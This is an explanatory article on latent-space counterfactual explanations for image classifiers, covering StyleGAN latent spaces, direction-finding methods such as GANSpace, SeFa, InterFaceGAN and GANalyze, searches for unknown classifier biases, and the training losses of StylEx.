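# Latent-space counterfactual explanations with generative adversarial networks

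## What is a latent-space counterfactual explanation?

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a score to each of several classes, such as "cat" and "dog". A latent-space counterfactual explanation is an attempt to find out which visible features of the picture affected those scores. It uses a second model, an image generator, which turns a list of numbers (the latent code) into a picture. The method changes the code until the classifier gives a different output, then shows the pictures from before and after the change side by side. If the only visible difference is that the cat has larger pupils in the second picture, the classifier may be responding to pupil size.

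Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used generative adversarial networks (GANs). Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, have since become the standard, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how researchers now build counterfactuals with them. Some researchers still work with GANs. For example, in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) searched the latent spaces of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3.

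### What a counterfactual claims

Before counterfactual explanations were used on images, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The general form is that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those variables had been different and everything else had been the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the output differs.

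A counterfactual explanation describes the model and may not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a colleague for being a Capricorn. The belief depends on the star sign, even though trustworthiness does not. Lang and Mosseri (2022) make the same point in *Introducing StylEx* about their method for images, which "explains a classifier, not reality".

If changing a feature changes the output, the output depends on that feature, but a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still affect the output. Wachter and colleagues saw this with a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students, even though the same network scored both groups.

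*Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced StylEx, a GAN trained around one classifier, gives an example for images using a cat-or-dog classifier. If the pupils were larger, the probability of "cat" would drop by 10%. Replacing the cat with an arbitrary photograph of a dog would change the output far more, but it would also change nearly everything else in the image, so it wouldn't show which feature mattered. Income in the loan example is already a named variable, but an image consists of pixel values, with no variable for pupil size, so the method has to find the features as well as test them.

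### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common visual explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. A heatmap over a cat's eyes indicates that the eyes mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to the size of the pupils, their colour or the texture of the iris. *Explaining in Style* points out that it also doesn't show how to change the region to get a different output.

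Better heatmaps would not solve this problem. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built a classifier that keeps the patches of an image separate, so that its logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability) is a sum of contributions from the patches. These contributions give a heatmap directly from the model's own calculation, but each is a single number that does not separate the effect of the patch's shape from that of its colour or texture.

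Local shape, texture and colour are separable features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports experiments that removed one cue at a time from everyday photographs before classifying them. The experimenters shuffled patches to break up local shape, smoothed images to remove texture, and converted them to greyscale to remove colour. Relative accuracy per class averaged 0.62 without texture but only 0.24 without local shape. Recognition of zebras and spider's webs depended unusually little on local shape, while recognition of bath towels and stingrays depended unusually heavily on texture. A heatmap that covers the whole zebra would look much the same whichever of these cues the classifier used.

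There is also direct evidence that heatmaps can miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after planting a shortcut in the data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Here it was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that adding the cue to a new image made the classifier assign it to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

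Heatmaps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the tester already knew what to look for. They did worse on the blur, and they sometimes highlighted a shortcut in classifiers that did not use it. In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues found no sign that heatmaps helped people notice the fault, even when the researchers had warned them about it. The researchers did not test counterfactual images, so their results are evidence against relying on heatmaps but show little about whether counterfactual images work better.

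### The objective, and why it fails on pixels

Wachter and colleagues turned their definition into an optimisation problem. Write f for the model, x for the original input, y′ for the desired output and x′ for the counterfactual:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term is a classification loss, which is large when the output is far from the target. The second is a distance, which is large when x′ is far from x. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The model stays fixed while the input changes.

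The counterfactual then depends heavily on the choice of d. For the law school network, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would bring various students to an average predicted grade. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, the counterfactual had a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. When they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, the counterfactual for the same student and network had a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

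The problem is worse with pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit moves by 0.01, on average, per unit of change in one of these numbers. If every number shifts by 1/255, a single brightness step in an ordinary image file, in the direction that raises the logit, nobody will see the difference. But the logit will rise by 196,608 × 0.01 / 255, or about 7.7, which in a two-class classifier is enough to take a probability from 2% to 98%. The Euclidean distance between the two images is about 1.7, while turning a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white produces a distance of about 87. An objective that rewards small distances will therefore favour the invisible change.

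The result is an adversarial example, an image with a change that people do not see as meaningful but that alters the classifier's output. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and called such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They informally attributed it to the altered images falling slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one, and they thought more research was needed before anyone could rely on the method for images.

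A generator is one way to supply the possible worlds. The search now runs over latent codes z, and the generator g turns each candidate into a picture before the classifier scores it:

$$\min_{z}\ d(x,g(z)) + \lambda\,\ell(f(g(z)),y')$$

Here ℓ is again a classification loss. Every candidate lies in the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce. If that set contains only plausible images, invisible pixel noise should no longer be a possible solution. This condition matters because Zaher and colleagues argue that adversarial results can still occur in latent space.

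### GANs, autoencoders and encoders

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a pair of networks. The generator G takes a random latent code z and outputs an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Training pulls the two in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

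In each round, the training algorithm takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D to rate the real images higher and the generated ones lower. It then draws new codes and adjusts G so that D rates G's images higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to police, each improving in response to the other. In theory, the process ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the training data and D outputs one half for every image. In practice, G can map many codes to the same image and lose some of the variety in the data, and a search through the latent space cannot find images that G does not generate.

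The discriminator only distinguishes real images from generated ones. It is easy to confuse with the classifier under study, which plays no part in training an ordinary GAN.

A GAN also runs in one direction, from code to image, but explaining the classifier's output on a real photograph requires a code for that photograph. An autoencoder has both an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction (Michelucci, 2022, *An Introduction to Autoencoders*).

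The short code is a bottleneck, and its length limits how much of the image can be reconstructed. Michelucci trains autoencoders on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Almost all the reconstructed digits are legible when the code has 16 numbers, but when it has 8, a 4 is reconstructed as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3.

This kind of error matters a great deal for explanation because a classifier's output can change before anyone edits the image. A digit classifier might well give the reconstruction of a 4, which is the redrawn image before any edit, a different label from the original. The reconstruction gap is the difference between the classifier's output on an image and its output on the reconstruction.

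Finding the code of a given image for an already trained GAN is a separate problem, called GAN inversion. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three approaches. The first is to train an encoder, which is fast but loses details and sometimes changes a person's identity. The second is to optimise the code for each image, which reproduces the image better but takes much longer. The third is to start from an encoder's guess and refine it by optimisation. A newer survey, *Image Inversion* (2025), keeps the same division and also covers methods that adjust the generator itself to fit a single image.

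The latent code must reconstruct the image closely and respond sensibly to edits. According to *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), codes found by optimisation typically distort the image less but are harder to edit.

### The three latent spaces of StyleGAN

Much of the work on explanation uses StyleGAN or its successor, StyleGAN2. Karras, Laine and Aila developed StyleGAN at NVIDIA and described it in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Both generators transform the latent code twice before generating an image, so one can edit it at three stages.

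The first space, Z, holds the random input, which is 512 numbers drawn from a fixed distribution. An eight-layer mapping network turns these into a point in the space W, which also has 512 dimensions. Each layer of the generator then derives its own style values from that point, and each value controls the strength of one channel, a single grid of intermediate features. Together, the style values make up StyleSpace, or S.

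The intermediate step is meant to reduce entanglement, in which one latent direction changes several visible features together. Karras and colleagues illustrate entanglement with a set of training portraits that contains no long-haired men. The codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, and each must produce an image that resembles the training data, so the generator must warp the space so that no code produces a long-haired man. Moving in a straight line through Z can then change both hair length and masculinity. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping.

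In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how well each latent space separates features. They generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2, labelled them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and smiling, and computed two scores, disentanglement and completeness, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high when each number in the latent code captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute depends on only one number.

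| Space | Size (1024-pixel StyleGAN2) | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

In StyleSpace, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that control feature maps in the face model each consistently affect one part of the image. Separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. This is close to ideal for an explanation, because one can change a single feature by changing a single number.

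But the channels reflect what the generator learned from photographs. There is a clean control for earrings whether or not a given classifier responds to them, and a cue the classifier does use may have no channel of its own. StylEx tries to address this mismatch by bringing the classifier into the generator's training.

### From photograph to explanation

Most of the methods follow one pipeline, with variations at each step.

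1. The encoder finds a latent code for the photograph x. Running the generator on this code, unedited, gives the reconstruction x̂.
2. The method edits the code. It may add a latent direction (a fixed change meant to have the same visual effect on many images), shift a single StyleSpace value, or follow the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code, as Latent Shift does with an autoencoder of chest X-rays.
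3. The generator draws the counterfactual image x′ from the edited code.
4. The classifier scores x, x̂ and x′.
5. A person, or a program, compares the pictures and the scores.

The last step should compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction x̂, not the photograph x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the photograph, 0.70 on the reconstruction and 0.40 on the counterfactual. The edit accounts for a drop of 0.30. The other 0.20 is the reconstruction gap, which comes from whatever the encoder and generator failed to reproduce. Comparing the counterfactual with the photograph would wrongly attribute the whole drop of 0.50 to the larger pupils.

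The procedure described so far explains the classifier's score for one image. To learn about the classifier in general, one applies the same edit to many images and averages the change in score. Lang and Mosseri call the attributes found in these two ways image-specific and class-specific. Either can mislead when used in place of the other. An edit that raises the score by 0.4 on half the images and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest has an average effect of zero, even though it matters for every image. Conversely, an attribute with a strong average effect may have had no influence on the X-ray a doctor is asking about. For systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues expected statistics over many cases to be more useful than explanations of individual decisions.

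### Whose attribute is it?

Even when the score has changed and people can name a difference between the two images, it remains unclear what produced that difference. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, list three candidates: the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, and artefacts of the optimisation.

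The explanation is supposed to be about the classifier, but the classifier contributes only scores. The generator determines which pictures are available and which features change together. In the example of the portraits without long-haired men, suppose the classifier responds only to the shape of the jaw. An edit that lengthens the hair may also soften the jaw and so change the score, and a viewer who mainly notices the hair will attribute the change to it. The search procedure's distance measure, starting point and stopping rule select one counterfactual out of many. In the law student example, the grade-point average of 8.4 came from the distance measure, with no generator involved.

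Kelly and colleagues respond by not using a generator. Their method starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy, finds a similar scan that it labels diseased, and identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the diseased classification. It then moves a small region of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the classifier's output flips. The result need not look like a tumour, and they argue that auditing a classifier does not require it to. That position is defensible, but without the plausible images that made generators attractive, a person may be less able to recognise what the change represents.

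Methods that keep the generator must either accept or resolve an ambiguity about why an attribute changes. When one of these methods produces an image with larger pupils or a denser patch of lung, the classifier may rely on that attribute, or the generator may have added it because it tends to accompany something else in the training images.

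## Can directions found in an ordinary GAN explain a classifier?

An ordinary GAN is trained without the classifier, so researchers can use one face generator to examine any number of face classifiers. To do this, they need to choose a direction in the generator's latent space. They can list directions without using the classifier and then measure how much each one changes its score, or they can use the classifier's scores to find a direction.

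Either approach can show that the classifier is sensitive to some change the generator can produce, but it gives much weaker evidence about which visible feature is responsible.

Several of the methods began as image-editing tools, and the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still presents GANSpace as a way to control image synthesis.

### Listing directions first

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a generator's codes vary most. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest spread, and so on.

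1. Draw a million random codes z and pass them through the mapping network, which gives a million points w in the space W.
2. Run PCA on these points. The principal directions become the columns of a matrix V.
3. Edit an image by changing its code to w′ = w + Vx, where each number in x sets how far to move along one direction.
4. Look at the edited images and give each useful direction a name.

The computation takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 of the 512 directions account for 85% of the variance. Large changes of pose and viewpoint occur only in about the first 20. BigGAN, which generates images of a class the user chooses, has no W space, so Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the output of an early layer and used linear regression to find the change in z that corresponds to each component.

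Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispensed with the sampling. Their method, SeFa, uses only the generator's weights. The first step of a typical generator multiplies the code by a weight matrix A and adds a constant b, so moving the code by a distance α along a direction n has the same effect on every image at that step:

$$A(z+\alpha n)+b = (Az+b)+\alpha An$$

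If An is zero, the edit does nothing. SeFa therefore looks for the directions of length 1 that make An as long as possible:

$$n^*=\arg\max_{n^\top n=1}\ \lVert An\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier λ for the length constraint, gives AᵀAn = λn. The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA. Each eigenvalue λ equals the squared length of An, so the eigenvectors are ranked from largest eigenvalue to smallest. For StyleGAN, A holds the weights that turn a point in W into style values. The calculation takes less than a second. According to *OptGAN* (2022), this method is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on the codes.

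These directions are found without using the classifier, so the list is the same for every classifier. Turning the list into an explanation requires editing many images along each direction, scoring the results with the classifier, and ranking the directions by how much the score changes. Neither the GANSpace paper nor the SeFa paper does this. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, did it with other unsupervised methods as baselines for their own. They discarded the direction closest to the attribute that the classifier was supposed to predict, then kept whichever remaining direction changed the score most.

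Both lists put large variations first, so small ones may be missing from the lists and from any ranking of them. In an older GAN trained on celebrity faces, SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses, which Shen and Zhou explain are too small a variation to satisfy the objective. Their best direction for eyeglasses was the one they had labelled "gender". Moving along it raised an attribute predictor's score for eyeglasses by 0.09, for age by 0.46 and for masculinity by 0.55. A classifier that relied on eyeglasses would respond to this edit, but a viewer would see an older man. Missing small variations is a problem because a classifier may have learned a shortcut based on a small cue, such as the hospital tag on an X-ray.

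The training photographs also determine which features change together. When Härkönen and colleagues turned a dog's head, its mouth often opened. When they made a car look sportier, the background tended to become an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets. They suspect that these backgrounds reflect how marketing photographs show cars. If a car classifier's score rises along the "sporty" direction, the classifier may therefore be responding to the road.

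An edit that leaves the classifier's score unchanged can also mislead. The "wrinkles" direction aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face, and the "lipstick" direction did little to male faces. In these cases the score would stay the same because the image barely changed, whether or not the classifier uses wrinkles or lipstick.

### Learning one direction from the score

In *GANalyze*, Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019) used the scoring model during the search for latent directions. They studied what makes a picture memorable, so their scoring model was MemNet, which predicts how likely people are to remember an image. MemNet outputs a single score instead of classes, but the method would work the same way on a classifier's logit.

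The generator was BigGAN. Write G(z, c) for the image it draws from code z for object class c, and f for the scoring model. GANalyze learns one direction θ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\alpha}\Big[\big(f(G(z+\alpha\theta,c))-(f(G(z,c))+\alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

In words, moving a distance α along θ should raise the score by α, whatever the starting image. Training used 400,000 random codes, each with a random class and a random α between −0.5 and 0.5. Both networks stayed fixed during training. Each image's class also stayed fixed, so moving along θ could make a cheeseburger more memorable but could not turn it into a dog.

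On 7,500 test images, a single direction shared by all images raised the score by 0.68 for each unit of α, about two thirds of the requested change of 1.

As the score rose, the pictures changed in many ways at once. Objects grew larger, moved towards the centre and became rounder or squarer. Backgrounds became simpler, colours became brighter and redder, and dogs' eyes became more expressive. Goetschalckx and colleagues measured seven of these factors, and all of them increased along θ. The direction shows that MemNet responds to one or more of these changes, but not which ones.

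They then tested the edited images in a game where people pressed a key when they saw a picture for the second time. Increasing α by 0.1 multiplied the odds of recognition by about 1.2. This result supports MemNet as a model of human memory, but an explanation of MemNet could be correct even if the edits had no effect on anybody's memory.

The same experiment also offers a way to separate attributes that change together along a direction. Goetschalckx and colleagues trained a second direction using object size as the score instead of memorability. Enlarging the objects made images easier to remember, mostly when the edit made the objects bigger than in the original, but the memorability direction visibly changed more than object size. To use this method to explain MemNet, one would run MemNet on the enlarged images and compare the change in its score with the change along the memorability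 direction θ.

The objective in GANalyze specifies only the right change in score, so directions other than θ can also satisfy it. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (Kocasari, Bag and colleagues, 2022) found several directions that change images in different ways but have a similar effect on the scores for memorability, aesthetics and emotional tone. A person who sees only one of these directions can't know how the others would change the image.

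### Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring images

A classifier can also guide the search by sorting images. Shen, Gu and colleagues introduced one such method, InterFaceGAN, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019). They generated 500,000 faces and scored them with a network trained to recognise attributes such as age and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 latent codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, then used a linear support vector machine to find the hyperplane, a flat boundary, that best separated the two groups. Moving a code along the direction n, perpendicular to this boundary, edits the attribute. For example, moving it one way adds eyeglasses and moving it the other way removes them.

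The boundaries put at least 95% of clear held-out cases on the correct side, and between 75% and 90% of all generated faces. To explain a classifier, one would score the faces with that classifier.

The directions were far from independent. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the training photographs, in which people with eyeglasses tend to be older men. Shen and Zhou later found that moving along InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 and the masculinity score by 0.37.

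There is a simple correction. Given directions n₁ and n₂ of length 1, one subtracts from n₁ the part that points along n₂:

$$n_1-(n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

This worked well in Z, where Shen and colleagues could add eyeglasses while preserving age and gender. It failed in StyleGAN's W space. The age direction there also added eyeglasses, but it was already almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Perpendicular directions can still change the same feature in the image.

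Wu and colleagues avoided hyperplanes by looking for single StyleSpace values. They took a set of images that have an attribute, such as grey hair, and compared their style values with those of generated images in general. For one example image e and one channel u, the normalised difference is

$$\delta^e_u=\frac{s^e_u-\mu^p_u}{\sigma^p_u}$$

where s is the style value, and μᵖ and σᵖ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over all generated images. The relevance of the channel is then the size of the average difference over the examples, divided by its standard deviation:

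$$\theta_u=\frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

A channel ranks high if the examples differ from the general population by a large and consistent amount.

Wu and colleagues used classifiers to pick 1,000 strong examples of each of 26 attributes and inspected the 30 top-ranked channels by eye. For 16 attributes they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of these it was the top-ranked channel. Between 10 and 30 examples were usually enough, whereas InterFaceGAN used 20,000 images. They also edited gender, grey hair and lipstick with StyleSpace, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, and measured how much the logits for other attributes changed for the same change in the intended attribute's logit. StyleSpace changed the other logits least in every case.

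The ranking measures association, which is not enough to explain a classifier. Suppose a classifier responds only to grey hair. The faces it scores highly will mostly be old, so channels for wrinkles may rank high as well. To find out whether the classifier responds to a channel, one has to change that channel and score the image again. For the other 10 attributes, including "young" and "chubby", there was no single channel to change.

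### Searching for an unknown bias

The methods so far need a score or an attribute that somebody has already named. Li and Xu set out to find attributes that nobody had thought of. A gender classifier, for example, should give the same answer when only the lighting changes. If it doesn't, they call lighting a biased attribute.

They represent the unknown attribute as a hyperplane in latent space with a perpendicular direction w_b. From a starting code z on the hyperplane, they take N steps along this direction, generate an image at each step and classify it. With P(t | image) for the classifier's probability of the attribute t that it is meant to predict, and ŵ_b for w_b scaled to length 1, the total variation loss is

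$$\mathcal{L}_V=-\log\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\Big|P\big(t\mid G(z+\alpha_{i+1}\hat w_b)\big)-P\big(t\mid G(z+\alpha_i\hat w_b)\big)\Big|$$

The loss decreases as the probability changes more from one image to the next. Because the loss uses the absolute value of each change, increases and decreases count equally, so a direction along which the probability goes up and down can have as low a loss as one along which it rises steadily.

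On its own this loss has an easy and useless solution. Nothing moves a gender classifier like changing the person's gender. A second term therefore penalises overlap with the direction w_t of the target attribute and with the directions w_k of any biases the user already knows about:

$$\mathcal{L}_\perp=w_b^\top w_t+\sum_{k\in K}w_b^\top w_k,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_V+\lambda\mathcal{L}_\perp$$

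The directions are meant to be perpendicular, so their dot products should be near zero. However, the published formula has no absolute value, so it would favor negative products. Gradient descent adjusts the hyperplane while the generator and classifier stay fixed.

In their main test, Li and Xu planted a known bias in the training data. They used two collections of simple images, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and dSprites (drawn shapes), and trained classifiers on skewed samples in which, for example, large objects were mostly hearts. The planted attribute matched the target in 90% of the training images. The generators were variational autoencoders (VAEs), autoencoders that can also produce new images, with codes of only 10 numbers. Across 480 settings, Li and Xu used the absolute cosine to compare the discovered direction with the true directions of the planted bias and the target.

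| Images | Method | Cosine with planted bias | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | Best single VAE coordinate | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| SmallNORB | Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| SmallNORB | Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| dSprites | Best single VAE coordinate | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| dSprites | Hessian Penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| dSprites | Li and Xu | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The Hessian Penalty is an unsupervised method that looks for directions whose effects on the image do not interact. Li and Xu judge success by the gap between the two cosines, and their method performs best on this measure for both collections.

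The cosines are low. In a space of 10 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 with any fixed direction. By this measure, the method came no closer to the planted bias than a random direction would. Its advantage came from avoiding the target, whose direction the experimenters had supplied. On SmallNORB, when they removed the penalty, the cosines were 0.25 with the bias and 0.27 with the target, about what random directions would give. The strength of the bias also made little difference, as the cosine with the planted attribute was 0.23 when 75% of the training images followed the pattern and 0.25 when 99% did.

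The cosine could be low even if the pictures were right, since some of the numbers in a VAE's code may have little visible effect. But the classifier's responses also suggest that the search had mixed several attributes. On SmallNORB, the discovered directions changed the probability by an average of 0.13 per step, compared with 0.06 for the true direction of the planted bias and 0.05 for that of the target. Li and Xu explain that their directions still vary both attributes, but the two effects add up to only 0.11, so other features were probably changing as well.

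A search for the direction that most changes a classifier's score is likely to find a mixture of features. Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit of movement along a direction for pupil size and by 4 along a perpendicular direction for fur colour. The score rises fastest, by 5 per unit, along a direction that combines 0.6 of the pupil direction with 0.8 of the fur direction, so the search will find this mixture rather than either feature alone.

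Li and Xu then turned to StyleGAN and to gender classifiers trained on two collections of face photographs, CelebA and FFHQ. Nobody knows the true biases of these classifiers, so they tried known directions for age, smiling, eyeglasses and pose, and used the one that most changed the classifier's output as the correct answer. The discovered direction had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with this reference direction in one of four combinations of classifier and generator, and between 0.05 and 0.07 in the other three. Chance would give about 0.035 in a space of 512 dimensions, so the method did better here, though only one result is clearly strong.

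When Li and Xu added those four attributes to the penalty, the search found new ones, including lighting and a mixture of baldness and hair length. Ten people who looked at the image sequences mostly agreed on these names in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, they most often named age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude. The participants were asked to name only the most noticeable attribute, so the study could not show how often something else changed too. Li and Xu report that the lighting direction also altered beards.

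The most surprising findings came from objects and scenes. For these, the researchers used generators that each produce images of only one category. A cat generator cannot turn the cat into something else, so no penalty was needed to prevent that. The classifier's probability for "tower" depended on whether the building looked like the Eiffel Tower, and its probability for "bedroom" depended on the number of beds. The method is most convincing here as a source of hypotheses that a person would not have thought to test.

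### Shifts that depend on the image

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, trained a small network, the shift predictor, to propose a new code for each image instead of applying one fixed direction to every image. Its inputs are the original code and a list of desired attributes, such as "bald" or "heavy makeup". The training loss penalizes failing to produce those attributes, as judged by an attribute classifier, and moving too far from the original code. The generator, StyleGAN2, stays fixed.

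They applied it to a classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive, trained on CelebA. For 200 generated faces, they changed one of six attributes at a time and recorded how often the label flipped. Adding heavy makeup or making the face younger most often changed the label from "unattractive" to "attractive".

As a check, Alipour and colleagues repeated the procedure on a logistic regression whose coefficients they could read, and the attributes with large coefficients came out as important. This was an easy test because the regression took its inputs from the same kind of attribute predictions that had trained the shifts, so every cue it could use was already among the attributes tested. With an ordinary image classifier, a shift towards "heavy makeup" can also change other features of the face, and Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate the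 effects of different attributes.

### Choosing between a list and a search

Unsupervised directions can only capture what varies in the generator's training images. A guided search can find a combination of attributes that none of these directions captures, but it may merge many attributes into one direction. Alipour and colleagues point out that unsupervised directions can also merge attributes and are often hard to name. A reasonable procedure is to run a guided search to see how far the classifier's score can move, then test individual StyleSpace channels to see how much of that movement each can reproduce.

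Even when the classifier guides the search, the biases found still depend on the generator and on which of its latent spaces is searched. Li and Xu found the direction for baldness and hair length when they searched StyleGAN's W space but not when they searched Z, even though the generator could produce the change in both cases.

The generator's training data matter too. When Li and Xu trained the VAEs on the same skewed images as the classifier, the gap between the two cosines for the best single coordinate fell from 0.05 to −0.01, while their own method's gap barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11. They acknowledge that no search can find an attribute missing from the generator's training images, and recommend training the generator on the classifier's training data or on a larger, more varied collection. Even then, the attribute may not have its own direction, which is the problem StylEx tries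 to solve. Its inventors compared StyleGANs trained with and without the classifier.

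## How does StylEx train a GAN around one classifier?

An ordinary GAN may have no single control for the feature that a classifier depends on, and sometimes it can't generate that feature at all. StylEx changes the training so that leaving the feature out raises the generator's loss. It first trains a version of StyleGAN2 to reproduce photographs while preserving one fixed classifier's output. An algorithm called AttFind then searches the generator's StyleSpace for single values that change the classifier's score.

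StylEx produces a short list of edits that people can mostly recognise and that often flip the classifier's decision. The share of this result that comes from classifier-specific training ranges from almost none for faces to all of it for retinas. A high flip rate is also hardest to interpret where that training matters most.

### Training the generator

Three networks train together: an encoder E, a generator G and a discriminator D. The classifier C stays fixed throughout. For each training photograph x:

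1. The encoder turns x into a latent code, E(x).
2. The classifier scores x, and the training program appends these scores, C(x), to the code. With 512 numbers in the code and two classes, the generator receives 514 numbers.
3. The generator's layers compute their style values from this input and draw the reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
4. The discriminator and the classifier both score x′, and the encoder does its own pass over it. The losses combine the results.

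The encoder replaces StyleGAN2's random input and mapping network, so the finished system can redraw and edit real photographs.

The original training code never became public. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system after corresponding with one of its inventors, and much of the practical detail comes from them. The encoder has the same architecture as StyleGAN2's discriminator. The inventors had tried two training regimes. One used only encoded photographs, and the other alternated these with random codes, for which only the adversarial loss applied. The replicators did not know which regime had produced the published results, but only the first regime converged for them.

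### The losses

*Explaining in Style* gives the total loss as a sum of four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\mathcal{L}_{reg}+\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss and path regularisation come from StyleGAN2 and don't involve the classifier. The adversarial loss trains the generator and discriminator against each other, as in any GAN. Path regularisation encourages equal-sized steps in the latent space W to change the picture by roughly equal amounts, which makes edits more predictable.

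The reconstruction loss has three terms. With the weights that van de Geijn and colleagues list for the original system, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+0.1\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x)+0.1\,\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term adds up the pixel differences between the photograph and its reconstruction. The second, a perceptual distance called LPIPS, runs both pictures through a separate image network and compares the internal activations, which tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The third encodes the reconstruction and measures how far its latent code is from the photograph's.

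None of these terms is very sensitive to a small detail. In an invented example, a retinal image of 256 by 256 pixels contains one bright deposit of 5 by 5 pixels. If the reconstruction omits the deposit and gets each of its pixels wrong by 0.3, the average error per pixel across the image is about 0.0001. A barely visible error of 0.01 in every pixel would make the average almost 90 times as large. A generator can therefore score well on pixel reconstruction while omitting the only sign of disease.

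The classification loss targets this problem. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the classifier's outputs on the reconstruction and on the photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}=D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\big]=\sum_y C_y(x')\log\frac{C_y(x')}{C_y(x)}$$

Here C stands for the class probabilities. If the classifier gives the photograph a 90% probability of disease and the reconstruction 20%, the loss is 1.36. If it gives the reconstruction 85%, the loss is only about 0.01. The loss in effect penalises the reconstruction gap, and training backpropagates it through the frozen classifier to update the generator and encoder.

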